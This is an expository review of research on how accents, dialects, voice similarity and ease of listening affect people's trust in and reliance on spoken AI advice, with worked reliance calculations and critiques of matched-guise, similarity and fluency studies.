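# How familiar dialects and voices affect trust in AI advice

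## What calibrated trust means and what listeners infer from a voice

An AI system can give spoken advice in any variety of a language for which its developers have built a voice. Suppose a woman in Upper Austria asks her phone's assistant whether she can take a cough syrup with her blood-pressure tablets, and it says yes. It could answer in standard German, sounding like a newsreader, or in the Bavarian dialect she speaks at home. The medical claim and the chance that it is wrong are the same either way. If the dialect makes her more likely to act on the answer, she benefits when the answer is right but runs a greater risk when it is wrong.

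Since the 1950s, psychologists have studied how the apparent source of a message changes its effect and what people infer from a speaker's language. Engineers have separately studied when operators should trust a machine. Both lines of research apply to spoken AI advice, because a developer can now choose where the speaker seems to come from without changing the advice.

### What listeners infer from speech

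An accent is a way of pronouncing a language that marks a speaker's region, class, ethnicity or first language. A dialect has its own vocabulary and grammar, and usually its own accent too. A sociolect, such as African American English, is a variety that belongs to a social group rather than a place. The standard variety is the form that schools, news programmes and government offices use. Synthetic voices that differ in dialect are harder to compare fairly than voices that differ only in accent, because they often cannot read out the same words.

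People form impressions of a speaker very quickly. Maltezou-Papastylianou, Scherer and Paulmann (2025), in *How do voice acoustics affect the perceived trustworthiness of a speaker?*, reviewed 24 studies, 14 of human speakers and 10 of artificial ones. They list gender, age, accent, mood and personality among the things people infer from a stranger's voice. Impressions of dominance can form within 25 milliseconds, while impressions of trustworthiness strengthen over exposures of up to 800 milliseconds. Preston (1963), in *Evaluational Reactions to English, Canadian French and European French Voices*, observed that listeners do not judge personality from speech very accurately. However, they often agree with one another, which suggests that they share stereotypes.

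Listeners infer from a speaker's language variety where the speaker comes from and something about their class, then apply whatever they believe about such people. Researchers commonly sort these judgments along two dimensions. Kircher (2014), in *Thirty Years After Bill 101*, calls them status, the practical value of a language, and solidarity, the feeling of attachment and belonging it evokes. Ratings of individual speakers show a similar split between competence (intelligent, ambitious) and warmth (kind, likeable). Preston grouped integrity traits, such as sincerity and dependability, separately. This seems sensible for advice, since a charming adviser may still be dishonest.

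Any two speakers differ in pitch, pace and much else besides their language, so comparing their ratings reveals little about how listeners judge the language itself. Lambert and three colleagues avoided this problem with the matched-guise method, in a Montreal study published in 1960. They recorded four bilingual men, each reading a passage of philosophical prose once in French and once in English. They mixed these eight recordings with two filler voices and told students that they would hear ten different men. The students rated each voice on traits such as intelligence and dependability. Since speaker and message stayed the same, any gap between a man's two sets of ratings presumably came from attitudes to the languages and the people who speak them. Both English Canadian and French Canadian students rated the men more favourably in English than in French.

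The same design works for two dialects, or for one text that a synthesizer reads in two accents. But Preston's follow-up with eight speakers found almost twice as many significant differences between individual speakers as between the two language guises, in every combination of speaker type and listener group but one. An experiment that uses a single voice for each variety therefore cannot separate the effect of the dialect from the effect of the voice.

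The method also works when listeners know they are hearing the same speaker twice. For *On matching speaker (dis)guises*, Soukup told 123 students in Vienna in spring 2012 that they would hear three speakers twice each, reading the same one-minute text on genetically engineered food in standard Austrian German and in Upper Austrian dialect. On a five-point scale, the male speaker scored 3.78 for "educated" in the standard and 2.90 in dialect, while his score for "honest" rose from 3.78 in the standard to 4.25 in dialect. Both women showed the same pattern. Scores for "trustworthy" hardly differed for the man (3.70 in the standard and 3.64 in dialect) or for one of the women. The other woman scored higher in dialect (3.46, against 2.98 in the standard), but her standard recording seems to have put listeners off for reasons specific to that recording.

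Dialect may have made the speakers sound more honest and less expert, with the two effects roughly cancelling out. Soukup's data cannot confirm this, because the students always heard the standard version first and Soukup asked them how the speakers would come across to a public audience rather than whom they themselves would believe.

### From a credible source to a changed opinion

Source credibility is how believable a speaker seems, and people judge it mainly by apparent competence and honesty. The classic demonstration that it changes opinions used written articles rather than voices. In *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, Hovland and Weiss (1951) gave Yale history students four short articles on open questions of the day, including whether a practical atomic submarine could be built at the time. Each article had a version for and a version against,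 and either version could be attributed to a source the students trusted or to one they did not. The submarine article was attributed either to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whom 93.7% of the students had rated trustworthy, or to the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, which 1.3% had rated trustworthy.

The main analysis covered the 61 students who attended all three sessions. With a trusted name on the article, opinion moved towards its conclusion in a net 23.0% of cases, compared with 6.6% with a distrusted name. The effect varied considerably by topic, from largest for the submarine article (36.0% with a trusted name and zero with a distrusted one) to slightly reversed for an article on the future of cinemas. The name made little difference to how much the students learned. They answered 84.0% of factual questions correctly after reading a trusted source and 81.5% after a distrusted one.

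Four weeks later the gap had closed. Agreement with the trusted sources had fallen by 10.7 percentage points and agreement with the distrusted ones had risen by 7.4. Hovland and Weiss thought students still remembered the arguments but no longer connected them with their sources. If voices work like bylines, an experiment that tests belief straight after listening may overstate how long a familiar voice matters. But a fading effect would do little to protect people who act on advice at once, as the woman with the cough syrup would.

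Hovland and Weiss also pointed out that, without a neutral source for comparison, they could not tell whether the trusted names had added persuasion or the distrusted names had taken it away. Comparisons of a dialect voice with a standard one have the same problem. Hovland and Weiss also measured movement towards an article's conclusion, whether or not that conclusion was true.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

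Engineers who study automation care whether the machine is right. In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See define trust as an attitude: the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help someone achieve her goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Experimenters usually measure it with ratings. Reliance is behaviour, which for advice means the share of suggestions the user follows. Trust influences reliance but does not fully determine it. An operator may trust an automatic controller but not use it, because she has no time to switch it on or is confident enough in her own skill to do without it.

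Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, argue that trust ratings do not measure whether people rely on AI appropriately. One person can trust a system because it seems aligned with her, without assessing its advice, while another can distrust a system but have to use it anyway. Among 729 search results, they found only 22 papers that measured appropriate reliance with objective metrics. A high trust rating for a dialect voice is therefore weak evidence of how a listener will use its advice, and even weaker evidence of whether she will use it appropriately.

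Trust is calibrated when it matches the adviser's ability to give correct advice. Lee and See call trust that exceeds this ability overtrust, and trust that falls short of it distrust. In their example of overtrust, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. They also describe paper-mill operators who distrusted automated controllers, rejected them and lost their benefits. Lee and See add that trust should have resolution, meaning that large differences in capability produce large differences in trust, and that it should be specific to the function and the moment. An assistant may be excellent on train times and poor on drug interactions, and if it speaks in the same warm dialect about both, the dialect doesn't help listeners judge which advice to trust.

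Trusting people are not necessarily gullible. In a 1993 experiment that Lee and See describe, people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation noticed 53.4% of its failures under one condition, while the others noticed 18.7%.

Overreliance is following wrong advice, and underreliance is rejecting correct advice. To observe them, an experimenter can record a person's own answer, show her the advice and record her final answer. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sorts the results into four outcomes, since she can keep or change a right answer after wrong advice, and keep or change a wrong answer after right advice. If her first answer agreed with the advice, the experimenter can't tell whether she relied on it, because she would have given the same final answer without it.

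### When more trust gives better answers

A little algebra shows why a rise in trust can be good or bad. Let *p* be the adviser's accuracy, the share of its advice that is correct. Let *Rc* be the share of correct advice that the user follows, and *Rw* the share of wrong advice that she follows. Let *u* be her accuracy on the occasions when she rejects the advice and answers for herself. Then

final accuracy = *p*[*Rc* + (1 − *Rc*)*u*] + (1 − *p*)(1 − *Rw*)*u*

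The first term covers correct advice. She follows it and is right, or rejects it and finds the right answer on her own with probability *u*. The second term covers wrong advice, where she can be right only if she rejects the advice and finds the right answer herself.

In an invented example where *u* = 0.5, a user hearing a neutral voice follows 80% of correct advice and 40% of wrong advice (*Rc* = 0.8, *Rw* = 0.4). With a familiar voice, she follows 90% of correct advice and 60% of wrong advice. Her final accuracy is 0.3 + 0.6*p* with the neutral voice and 0.2 + 0.75*p* with the familiar one.

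| Adviser's accuracy (*p*) | Final accuracy, neutral voice | Final accuracy, familiar voice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 60.0% | 57.5% |
| 0.67 (two thirds) | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 0.90 | 84.0% | 87.5% |

The lines cross at *p* = 2/3, so the familiar voice helps when *p* is higher and does harm when it is lower. For every 100 pieces of correct advice, the familiar voice leads the listener to accept 10 more of them, which adds only five right answers because she would have got the other five right anyway. For every 100 pieces of wrong advice, she accepts 20 more and gets ten fewer answers right. The gains and losses therefore balance when correct advice is twice as common as wrong advice.

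So higher trust is not in itself miscalibration. If the adviser is right 90% of the time, a user who followed all its advice would score 90%, which is better than with either voice, so the user with the neutral voice is too cautious. If the adviser is right half the time, following all its advice would score only 50%. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) uses similar baselines, the human alone and the AI alone, and compares them with the best result anyone could get by combining the information in both. The formula also counts every mistake equally. If a wrong "yes" could put someone in hospital and a wrong "no" means another night of coughing, the adviser would need to be right far more than two thirds of the time for the familiar voice to be worth having.

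In this example, the familiar voice makes the user more likely to follow any advice, but no better or worse at telling correct advice from wrong. With the neutral voice, her odds of following advice are 4 to 1 when it is correct and 2 to 3 when it is wrong. The familiar voice multiplies both odds by 2.25, to 9 to 1 and 3 to 2, so her odds of following correct advice are still six times her odds of following wrong advice.

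A voice could also make her worse at telling correct advice from wrong. With such a voice, she might follow 70% of correct advice and 50% of wrong advice. Her final accuracy would then be five percentage points lower than with the neutral voice at every value of *p*, so this voice would be the worse choice however accurate the adviser became. Yet if half the advice is correct, she follows 60% of it overall, the same as with the neutral voice, and an experimenter who counted only how often she followed advice would see no difference. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) makes the general point that the same rate of reliance can produce a range of final accuracies, from 33.3% to 100% in its worked case, depending on which recommendations people override.

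In experiments on written AI answers, some features of the response itself made people agree more with both correct and wrong answers, while others helped people tell them apart. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, had 308 people answer hard factual questions with the help of a language model whose answers were sometimes wrong. When the model gave only an answer, people agreed with 67.2% of the correct ones and 78.2% of the wrong ones. (They agreed more often with the wrong answers because the researchers had picked questions that most people in a pilot got wrong.) Adding an explanation raised agreement to 78.2% for correct answers and 82.8% for wrong ones. Adding links to sources instead raised agreement with correct answers to 73.4% and lowered agreement with wrong ones to 68.2%.

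These questions had only two possible answers, so anyone who rejected a wrong answer gave the right one, and the single *u* of the formula does not apply. Final accuracy is *p* × *Rc* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *Rw*). On Kim and colleagues' figures, explanations would improve final accuracy whenever the model was right more than about 30% of the time, although they increased overreliance. Links would improve it however often the model was right. To compare the effect of a familiar voice with these results, an experimenter has to report separately how much correct advice and how much wrong advice people followed.

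### Four views of what a familiar voice does

On the similarity-attraction view, people like and trust those who resemble them, so the woman in Upper Austria would follow the dialect voice more readily whether it was right or wrong. On the processing-fluency view, people trust speech that is easy to perceive and understand, so she would believe whichever voice was easier to follow, even if it was the standard one. A third view is that people trust the speech they expect from an expert, which may favour standard German for a question about medicines and dialect for one about the local hay harvest. The last view is that voice matters most at the start, and that she will go by the assistant's accuracy once she has seen it get enough things right and wrong.

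## The view that people trust voices like their own

People tend to like those who share their attitudes, personality or background, and likeable speakers tend to be more persuasive. The similarity-attraction view applies this to voices. Jaggy, Schwan and Meyerhoff (2025), in *AI-determined similarity increases likability and trustworthiness of human voices*, review several explanations. One is that people favour members of their own group, and an accent is a quick way to recognise one. Another, called implicit egotism, is that most people think well of themselves, and some of that good opinion may carry over to anyone who reminds them of themselves. A third is that people who notice a surface resemblance assume a deeper one. A listener who thinks an adviser shares her tastes will expect the adviser's recommendations to suit her. Evolutionary theorists would add that relatives often resemble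 each other, so natural selection may have favoured kindness towards people who seem similar.

These explanations lead to different predictions about the woman in Upper Austria. If group identity matters most, she should trust any speaker of her dialect, whether a young man or an old woman. If self-regard matters most, she should trust a voice that resembles her own individual voice, and speaking Bavarian might do little to make her trust a deep male voice. If she is guessing at shared tastes, the dialect should increase her trust when she asks where to eat, but much less when she asks about cough syrup, because whether two medicines interact doesn't depend on her tastes.

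All of this concerns people, and it applies to machines only if listeners treat a machine as they would a person. Clifford Nass, a communication researcher at Stanford, and several co-authors argued that people do this without thinking, even when they know they are dealing with a computer. In Nass and Lee (2000), *Does computer-generated speech manifest personality?*, extroverts and introverts visited a book-buying website and heard the same five reviews in a synthetic voice that sounded either extroverted or introverted. Nass and Lee (2001), in *Does computer-synthesized speech manifest personality?*, report that listeners recognised the personality in the voice and, when it matched their own, thought better of the voice, the reviewer and the reviews.

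This is about the strongest case for similarity-attraction. The voice's personality changed how people judged the text, even though the speech was unmistakably artificial and the personality had no bearing on whether a book was worth buying. However, choosing a book is a matter of taste, and so is the kind of advice in the main experiment on accents.

### Swedish and American accents

Nils Dahlbäck of Linköping University and Nass had already tested accents in 2001, when Swedish and American users tried a voice interface that spoke English with a Swedish or an American accent. Users trusted the system more when its accent matched theirs, found it more sociable and admitted to far more socially undesirable behaviour. The last result is unusual in this literature because it concerns something people did, although confiding in a machine is different from taking its advice. In another experiment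 by Nass and a co-author, white American and Korean participants heard product descriptions on a shopping site in a Korean or an American accent. They rated the speakers and the products more highly when the accent matched their own ethnicity.

The accent did not suggest in either experiment that a speaker knew more about the subject. Dahlbäck, Wang and colleagues therefore compared the effects of similarity and local knowledge in *Similarity is More Important than Expertise* (2007). They recruited 48 American and 48 Swedish students and told them they were evaluating a website where travellers post spoken tips. Each student heard eight tips in English about either New York or Stockholm, spoken with either an American or a Swedish accent. The tips covered subjects such as restaurants, skating and nightclubs. The researchers invented the places so that they could use the same text for both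 cities and change only the names.

The researchers used four speakers for each accent, two men and two women, so the result does not depend on one pleasant or unpleasant voice. After each tip, students rated the voice and the information on scales from 1 to 10.

| Rating | Americans, American voices | Americans, Swedish voices | Swedes, Swedish voices | Swedes, American voices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
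| Value of the information | 6.69 | 6.08 | 6.35 | 5.96 |
| Competence and honesty of the voice | 6.76 | 5.78 | 6.21 | 6.08 |
| Likeability of the voice | 6.97 | 5.94 | 6.08 | 5.78 |

Americans and Swedes both rated the information as more valuable when they heard it in their own accent. The gap was 0.61 points among Americans and 0.39 among Swedes, roughly half a standard deviation in each case. Americans also clearly favoured their own accent when rating the voice's competence and honesty, while Swedes barely distinguished between the two accents.

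The paper's abstract misleadingly describes listeners as seeing speakers with their own accent as more knowledgeable, even about a city the other speakers would know much better. But when the researchers asked how familiar the speakers were with the city, listeners rated the locals higher. For Stockholm, they gave Swedish speakers 7.86 and American speakers 7.14. For New York, they gave Americans 7.55 and Swedes 6.91, though that difference fell just short of statistical significance. So listeners noticed who was likely to know the city but did not value the information accordingly.

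The published figures do not establish even that similarity outweighs expertise. Each number in the table averages over both cities. American voices were local for New York and Swedish voices for Stockholm, so averaging cancels out any advantage of being local and leaves only a preference for one's own accent. Showing that this preference is stronger than respect for local knowledge would require separate figures for each city, such as how Swedes valued tips about New York from Swedes and from Americans, but the paper does not report them.

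People also have a sensible reason to prefer a compatriot's travel tips. A New Yorker knows more restaurants than a visiting Swede, but the Swede may have a better idea of what another Swede will enjoy or find expensive. Dahlbäck and colleagues raise this possibility and suggest repeating the work where culture matters less, such as in teaching. The students also believed they were hearing real travellers, whose accents gave clues to their backgrounds and perhaps their tastes, whereas a synthetic voice's accent shows only which voice a developer or user picked.

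What holds for national accents may not hold for dialects. Speakers of Bavarian and of standard Austrian German are compatriots, and many people speak both. Group identity might lead listeners to favour either variety, depending on which group they have in mind. In some experiments, people trusted a system that spoke dialect less than one that spoke the standard.

### Resemblance to the listener's own voice

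Jaggy and colleagues tested similarity more finely, by comparing each listener's own voice with the voices she heard. They used voiceprints, which are lists of numbers that represent how a person sounds. To make one, software converts a short recording into a chart of its frequencies over time, with more room for the frequencies that the human ear distinguishes best. A neural network then turns the chart into a list of 256 numbers. The researchers trained their network on about 1,000 hours of German speech from some 10,000 people to produce similar lists for recordings of the same speaker and dissimilar lists for different speakers.

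Each list can be pictured as an arrow in a space with 256 dimensions. The similarity of two voices is then the cosine of the angle between their arrows:

cosine similarity = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|)

Here **a** · **b** is the sum of the products of matching numbers, and |**a**| and |**b**| are the lengths of the arrows. The result is 1 when the arrows point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. If voiceprints had only two numbers, (3, 4) and (4, 3) would have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) would have a similarity of 0.

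The measure corresponds only loosely to what people hear. The median correlation between a listener's judgments and the cosine was 0.37 when 94 listeners judged how alike pairs of strangers sounded, but only 0.11 when 90 others compared strangers' voices with their own. People were also generally reluctant to say that anyone sounded like them.

In the fifth and last experiment, 93 German participants first recorded their own voices. Each then heard clips of up to five seconds from 100 speakers of the same gender, chosen to cover a wide range of similarity to the participant's voice, and rated how likeable and trustworthy each speaker seemed. More similar voices got slightly higher ratings. The median individual correlation was 0.16 for trustworthiness and 0.15 for likeability, so similarity accounts for less than 3% of the variation in how a typical participant ranked the speakers. The paper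 also reports a statistical model that accounts for about 96% of the variation in trustworthiness, but the researchers fitted it to ten averages, one for each band of similarity, and averaging removes nearly all the other differences between voices.

Trustworthiness ratings rose more steeply with similarity among the most similar voices. On a scale from 0 to 1, the fitted curve gives a rating of 0.50 for a voice with a cosine similarity of 0 and about 0.61 for one at 0.5. A clone of the listener's own voice would be more similar still, which is why Jaggy and colleagues worry about misuse, but the experiment didn't test clones. Every voice was a recording of a person, and the experiment used AI only to measure similarity, although some press accounts presented it as a study of AI voices.

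In a check with 98 other listeners, Jaggy and colleagues found almost no link between how typical a voice was and how trustworthy it seemed (a median correlation of 0.04). This is evidence against the objection that people simply trust average-sounding voices, which would also resemble most participants' own.

It is less clear what kind of similarity the listeners were responding to. The cosine similarity between voiceprints predicted trust slightly better than it predicted whether people thought a voice sounded like theirs, though the two results come from different samples. Perhaps people respond to a resemblance without noticing it. A voiceprint may also reflect age or regional accent as well as individual timbre, in which case the experiment can't show whether listeners favored voices that resembled their own or voices from their own group. The clips contained no advice, so the experiment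 doesn't test whether listeners were guessing at shared tastes.

### Gender, age and personality

A voice can match its listener in gender and age as well as accent. *Sound familiar?* (UMSI, 2025), a news release from the University of Michigan School of Information, describes an online study of more than 300 American drivers. The drivers watched six short videos of a self-driving car whose voice explained what it was doing, and rated their trust after each one. A voice of the driver's own gender raised both cognitive trust, the belief that the car is smart and reliable, and affective trust, an emotional bond with it. A voice of similar age mainly raised affective trust.

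Zhang, Yang and Robert (2025), in *Artificial intelligence voice gender, gender role congruity, and trust in automated vehicles*, found that a voice of the listener's own gender increased both kinds of trust when that gender also fitted the stereotype for the voice's role. Matching the listener's gender helped less when it did not fit the stereotype. Listeners seem to have considered whether the voice suited the job as well as whether it resembled them.

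In the news release, the researchers treat greater trust as a benefit, and Yang calls it crucial for public safety. Whether it is a benefit depends on how well the car drives. Changing the car's voice from male to female doesn't affect its brakes or sensors, so a passenger who trusts the car more because of the new voice has no new evidence of its reliability.

*Investigating How Perceived Voice Assistant Gender and Age Impact User Trust* (2024), Goodman's thesis at North Carolina State University, comes closer to the cough-syrup case. Goodman recruited 77 adults under 30 and 73 aged 65 or over, with about as many men as women in each group. They read descriptions of a patient's symptoms along with three possible diagnoses, one calling for self-care, one for an appointment and one for immediate treatment. A synthetic voice then picked one. It might say, for example, that the symptoms suggested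 meningitis and that the patient should seek immediate care. Participants reported how likely they were to rely on each recommendation. Everyone heard four assistants, which sounded like a younger man, an older man, a younger woman and an older woman.

Goodman found no consistent tendency for people to place the most trust in the voice that matched their age and gender, such as young women trusting the young woman's voice most. Actual overlap in age and gender did not significantly predict trust, and matching made no detectable difference to how likely people said they were to follow the advice. But participants' answers about how similar each assistant seemed to them did predict trust in all four voices, accounting for between 13% of the variation in trust (for the older man's voice) and 21% (for the younger man's).

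The test of age was weak. Goodman made the "older" voices by slowing and lowering the younger ones and adding a slight tremor, but listeners put the older man at 43 and the older woman at 39 on average. The older participants were about 70, so none heard a voice that sounded their age. The test of gender was stronger, since more than 90% of participants identified the gender of each voice as intended.

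Perceived similarity is also hard to interpret as a cause of trust. Participants judged both after hearing an assistant's recommendations, so someone who found the advice sensible may have concluded that the assistant was like her. Even if similarity does increase trust, developers may find it hard to produce the effect on purpose, because they can match a user's gender, age or dialect but cannot directly control how similar the assistant seems to her. The woman in Upper Austria might think a synthetic Bavarian voice sounds like a neighbour, or she might hear it as a Viennese software company's imitation of one.

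Goodman also cites other researchers' studies for and against this view. In one study, patients who felt more similar to an animated hospital discharge nurse reported more trust in it and a stronger intention to follow its advice. In another, older listeners found younger speakers more trustworthy than speakers their own age.

Two studies from the Georgia Institute of Technology return to personality, the trait Nass and Lee began with, using much more natural voices. Kai Hackney and colleagues used ElevenLabs' speech software to generate voices from recordings of four people, a very extroverted and a much less extroverted speaker of each sex. Each voice read a passage about job burnout that lasted nearly five minutes. In *Exploring the Interplay Between Voice, Personality, and Gender in Human-Agent Interactions* (Hackney, Zangari and colleagues, 2026), 388 students rated how extroverted the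 voices sounded. They heard a difference in extroversion between the two women but not between the two men. Students' own extroversion correlated weakly with how extroverted they thought the first voice was (0.12). After the researchers corrected for the number of tests, this correlation remained significant only among male students.

*Exploring the Effects of Personality in Human-Agent Interactions* (Hackney, Sora-Cardenas and colleagues, 2026) reports a second study, in which 146 students were asked how much they liked the same voices. It found no significant overall correlation between listeners' extroversion and how much they liked the first voice they heard. This result is weak evidence about matching, because the similarity-attraction view predicts that extroverts will like extroverted voices more than introverts do and introverted voices less, and these two effects would cancel out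 when all the voices are combined.

The separate figures are more informative, and they count against the view. For extroverted voices, the correlation was almost exactly zero. For introverted voices, it was 0.28 in the wrong direction, meaning that more extroverted listeners tended to like them more. Hackney and colleagues rightly treat this last result as exploratory, because they had not planned the comparison.

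The experiment with 146 students does not establish that Nass and Lee's effect disappears once voices sound human. Nearly half of the students started with a male voice, and the earlier study suggests that listeners could not tell the extroverted man from the introverted one. If these students couldn't either, a similar personality was unlikely to attract them. Each combination of sex and personality also had only one speaker, and the introverted man had a noticeable Southern accent. Other research on matching personality is mixed. Hackney and colleagues describe an experiment in which drivers liked and trusted an in-car assistant more when its personality matched theirs, and another, on mental health, in which matching the extroversion of a virtual human's voice had no such effect. I suspect that personality in a voice is too faint a signal to rely on, but the tests so far are not good enough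 to settle the question.

### From ratings to reliance

Almost all of this evidence consists of ratings, which cannot show that anyone trusts a voice more than its accuracy warrants. Nobody could have measured accuracy in the Stockholm and New York experiment, because the tip was about a Thai restaurant that did not exist.

The similarity-attraction view predicts that listeners will follow more advice from a voice like their own, whether the advice is right or wrong. But people may instead listen more attentively to a voice they like and so catch more of its mistakes. Listeners would give the voice the same high rating for trustworthiness in either case.

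Ratings give some indication of first impressions, which may matter when people use an assistant once and act on what it says. Even then, ratings are only a rough guide to whether people will rely on the assistant. In Goodman's experiment, people who trusted the assistants more also said they were more likely to rely on them, but the correlation was only 0.48, and the question was about a fictional patient.

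*Busting the one voice fits all myth* (2023) is a rare study in which the message was known to be wrong. It reports that people found a voice assistant more attractive when they thought its voice resembled theirs, and that those who had customized the assistant also found it more credible. Yet when the system automatically matched the assistant's personality to the user, some users seem to have resisted its message. After exposure to misinformation, as many as 38% of unvaccinated participants changed their minds in favour of vaccination. If that result holds up, similarity may work quite differently when a user chooses it than when a company imposes it, and a matched voice could sometimes make people less likely to accept a falsehood.

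The students in Dahlbäck and colleagues' accent experiments may have preferred their own accent because it took less effort to follow, rather than because they were drawn to people like themselves. Better measures of reliance would not solve this problem with the accent experiments. Americans usually find American English easier to follow than Swedish-accented English, and Swedes may find a Swedish accent easier than Americans do. The researchers avoided accents that were too strong to understand, but listeners can understand every word and still work harder to follow some voices than others.

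## The view that people believe what is easy to hear

Processing fluency is how easily a person perceives and understands a message. Some psychologists think people mistake this ease for a sign of truth.

A listener understands a familiar way of speaking easily because she has had years of practice matching its sounds to words. She doesn't notice that the accent made the message easy to take in, so she credits the ease to the message itself, and the message seems right. If the woman in Upper Austria follows Bavarian more easily than standard German, the assistant's "yes" about the cough syrup will seem slightly more plausible to her in Bavarian, even if she doesn't especially like the voice.

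In an early demonstration in 1999, Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against the background. People judged the statements truer when they were easier to read. Rhyme seems to have a similar effect, since people find "woes unite foes" more accurate than "woes unite enemies". Font colour does not signal membership of a social group, so group loyalty cannot explain Reber and Schwarz's result. The fluency view also applies to machines without the assumption, needed for similarity-attraction, that listeners treat them as people.

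### Why ease might pass for truth

Lev-Ari and Keysar (2010), in *Why don't we believe non-native speakers?*, suggest that people learn this habit from experience. True statements get repeated more often than false ones, and repetition makes a statement easier to process, so ease carries some information about truth. Suppose, as an invented example, that 60% of the true statements a person hears feel easy, but only 40% of the false ones. By Bayes' rule,

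odds of truth after noticing ease = prior odds × (share of true statements that feel easy ÷ share of false statements that feel easy)

The ratio is 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, so a statement she would otherwise have given even odds of being true now has odds of 3 to 2, or a 60% chance. This inference is reasonable when the ease comes from repetition. When the ease comes from the speaker's accent, true and false statements are equally likely to feel easy, so the ratio is 1 and her belief should not change. If she applies the factor of 1.5 anyway, she will believe both correct and incorrect advice more readily.

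Lev-Ari and Keysar support the idea that people learn the cue by citing experiments that exposed people to the opposite pattern, in which ease went with falsehood. People then began to treat ease as a sign that a statement was false.

People tend to believe a statement more when they hear or read it again, which is called the illusory truth effect. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) covers 182 studies with 31,184 participants. Whether a speaker's accent affects belief is much less certain.

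Fluency and group loyalty lead to different predictions when the clearest speaker comes from outside the listener's group. If people believe what is easy to hear, a crackling phone line should make a neighbour less credible, and careful diction should make a foreigner more so. Awareness should also matter, because a listener who realises that an accent is making her work harder can allow for it, while realising that a speaker is a compatriot gives her no reason to like him less.

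### Messengers with foreign accents

A foreign accent can evoke stereotypes as well as take more effort to understand, so Lev-Ari and Keysar tried to make the stereotypes irrelevant. They recruited 30 native speakers of American English as listeners, excluded two who guessed the purpose, and explained that the speakers were only reading sentences the experimenter had written. To demonstrate this, they had each listener record five trivia statements before telling them which were true. A speaker's background should then have had no bearing on whether a statement was true, such as the claim that a giraffe can go without water longer than a camel. An AI assistant is in a similar position, because its accent gives no information about where its answer came from.

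Each listener heard 45 statements, 15 each from native speakers, speakers with a mild foreign accent and speakers with a heavy one, and marked each statement on a 14 cm line running from "definitely false" to "definitely true". In a second experiment, the researchers told 27 people beforehand that the study was about whether hard-to-understand speakers are less likely to be believed. These listeners also rated how hard each speaker was to understand.

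| Speakers' accent | Average rating without a warning (cm) | Average rating with a warning (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| Native | 7.59 | 7.47 |
| Mild foreign | 6.95 | 7.52 |
| Heavy foreign | 6.84 | 6.90 |

Without the warning, a foreign accent lowered belief by about 5% of the length of the rating line, just enough to move the average from the true side of the midpoint to the false side. With the warning, the effect disappeared for mild accents but not for heavy ones.

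The results only partly fit the fluency view. A heavy accent takes more effort to understand than a mild one, so it should have lowered belief more in the first experiment, but the two ratings hardly differed. Lev-Ari and Keysar suggest that listeners may have noticed the heavy accents and corrected for them, though not by enough. That could also explain why the warning had so little effect for heavy accents. But a heavy accent may also lower belief for other reasons, such as a poor opinion of foreigners, which a warning about effort would not remove. Listeners could not identify the speakers' native languages, which makes stereotypes about particular nations an unlikely cause but does not rule out a general distrust of outsiders. The warning also revealed what the researchers were looking for, and some people may have adjusted their answers to seem fair.

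Participants said they already knew whether a statement was true in only 6.1% of cases, or fewer than three statements each. Lev-Ari and Keysar found no sign that this knowledge reduced the effect, but the test was weak with so few cases. The experiment is therefore a poor guide to how people treat advice they can check against what they know.

### Practice with an accent

If effort causes the penalty, practice should reduce it. Boduch-Grabka and Lev-Ari tested this in 2021 with 220 native English speakers. Some first listened to eight short stories read by speakers with Polish accents, while the others heard British speakers. Everyone then rated 50 trivia statements, half in each accent, from 0 (false) to 100 (true). Finally, they typed out eight sentences spoken with a Polish accent. Barlow, Beardsley and colleagues (2024), in *The effects of exposure and explicit stereotypes on veracity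 judgments*, calculated these averages from the original data:

| Measure | After British-accented stories | After Polish-accented stories |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in British-accented statements | 60.48 | 57.96 |
| Belief in Polish-accented statements | 38.23 | 43.77 |
| Words typed correctly, out of 60 | 35.99 | 51.71 |

Practice narrowed the gap in belief from about 22 points to 14. Boduch-Grabka and Lev-Ari's statistical analysis suggested that people believed the Polish-accented statements more because they had learned to understand the accent better.

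These figures support the fluency view less strongly than they appear to, for two reasons. Nearly a third of the narrowing came from lower belief in the British-accented statements, and it is not obvious why practice with Polish accents would lower it. The typing test also reused recordings from the stories, so people who had heard the Polish-accented stories were typing out sentences they had already heard from the same speakers. Their scores probably overstate how much they had learned about the accent in general.

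### Failures to replicate

Barlow and colleagues repeated the experiment in November 2022 with the same recordings and a plan registered in advance. Among the 216 people they analysed, average belief ranged from 53.20 to 54.83 across the combinations of accent and practice. Neither the Polish accent nor practice made a detectable difference.

This failure does not refute the mechanism, because practice made no difference to comprehension either. People typed about 50 of the 60 words correctly whichever stories they had heard. Even without practice, they did nearly as well as people in the original experiment did after practice. Barlow and colleagues suggest that their participants may have met a wider range of accents in daily life. If they had little trouble understanding the Polish accent, the fluency view predicts that it would reduce their belief only slightly or not at all.

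This defence is limited because everyone typed out only Polish-accented sentences, so the scores cannot establish that Polish-accented speech was as easy to follow as British speech. The scores also do not measure how hard people worked to catch the words, and on the fluency view that effort alone should lower belief, even when the listener understands everything. Fluency may still affect belief, but the replication removes much of the best evidence that it does.

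Other researchers have also failed to find the effect. *Foreign accent does not influence cognitive judgments* (Souza and Markman, 2013) repeated Lev-Ari and Keysar's test with Brazilian Portuguese and Korean accents and found no difference in belief. Stocker (2017) tested French, Swiss German, Italian and English accents on Swiss listeners and also found no effect on how true the statements seemed. In a separate task, Stocker's listeners showed stereotypes about the credibility of non-native speakers, so people can hold these stereotypes without applying them to trivia.

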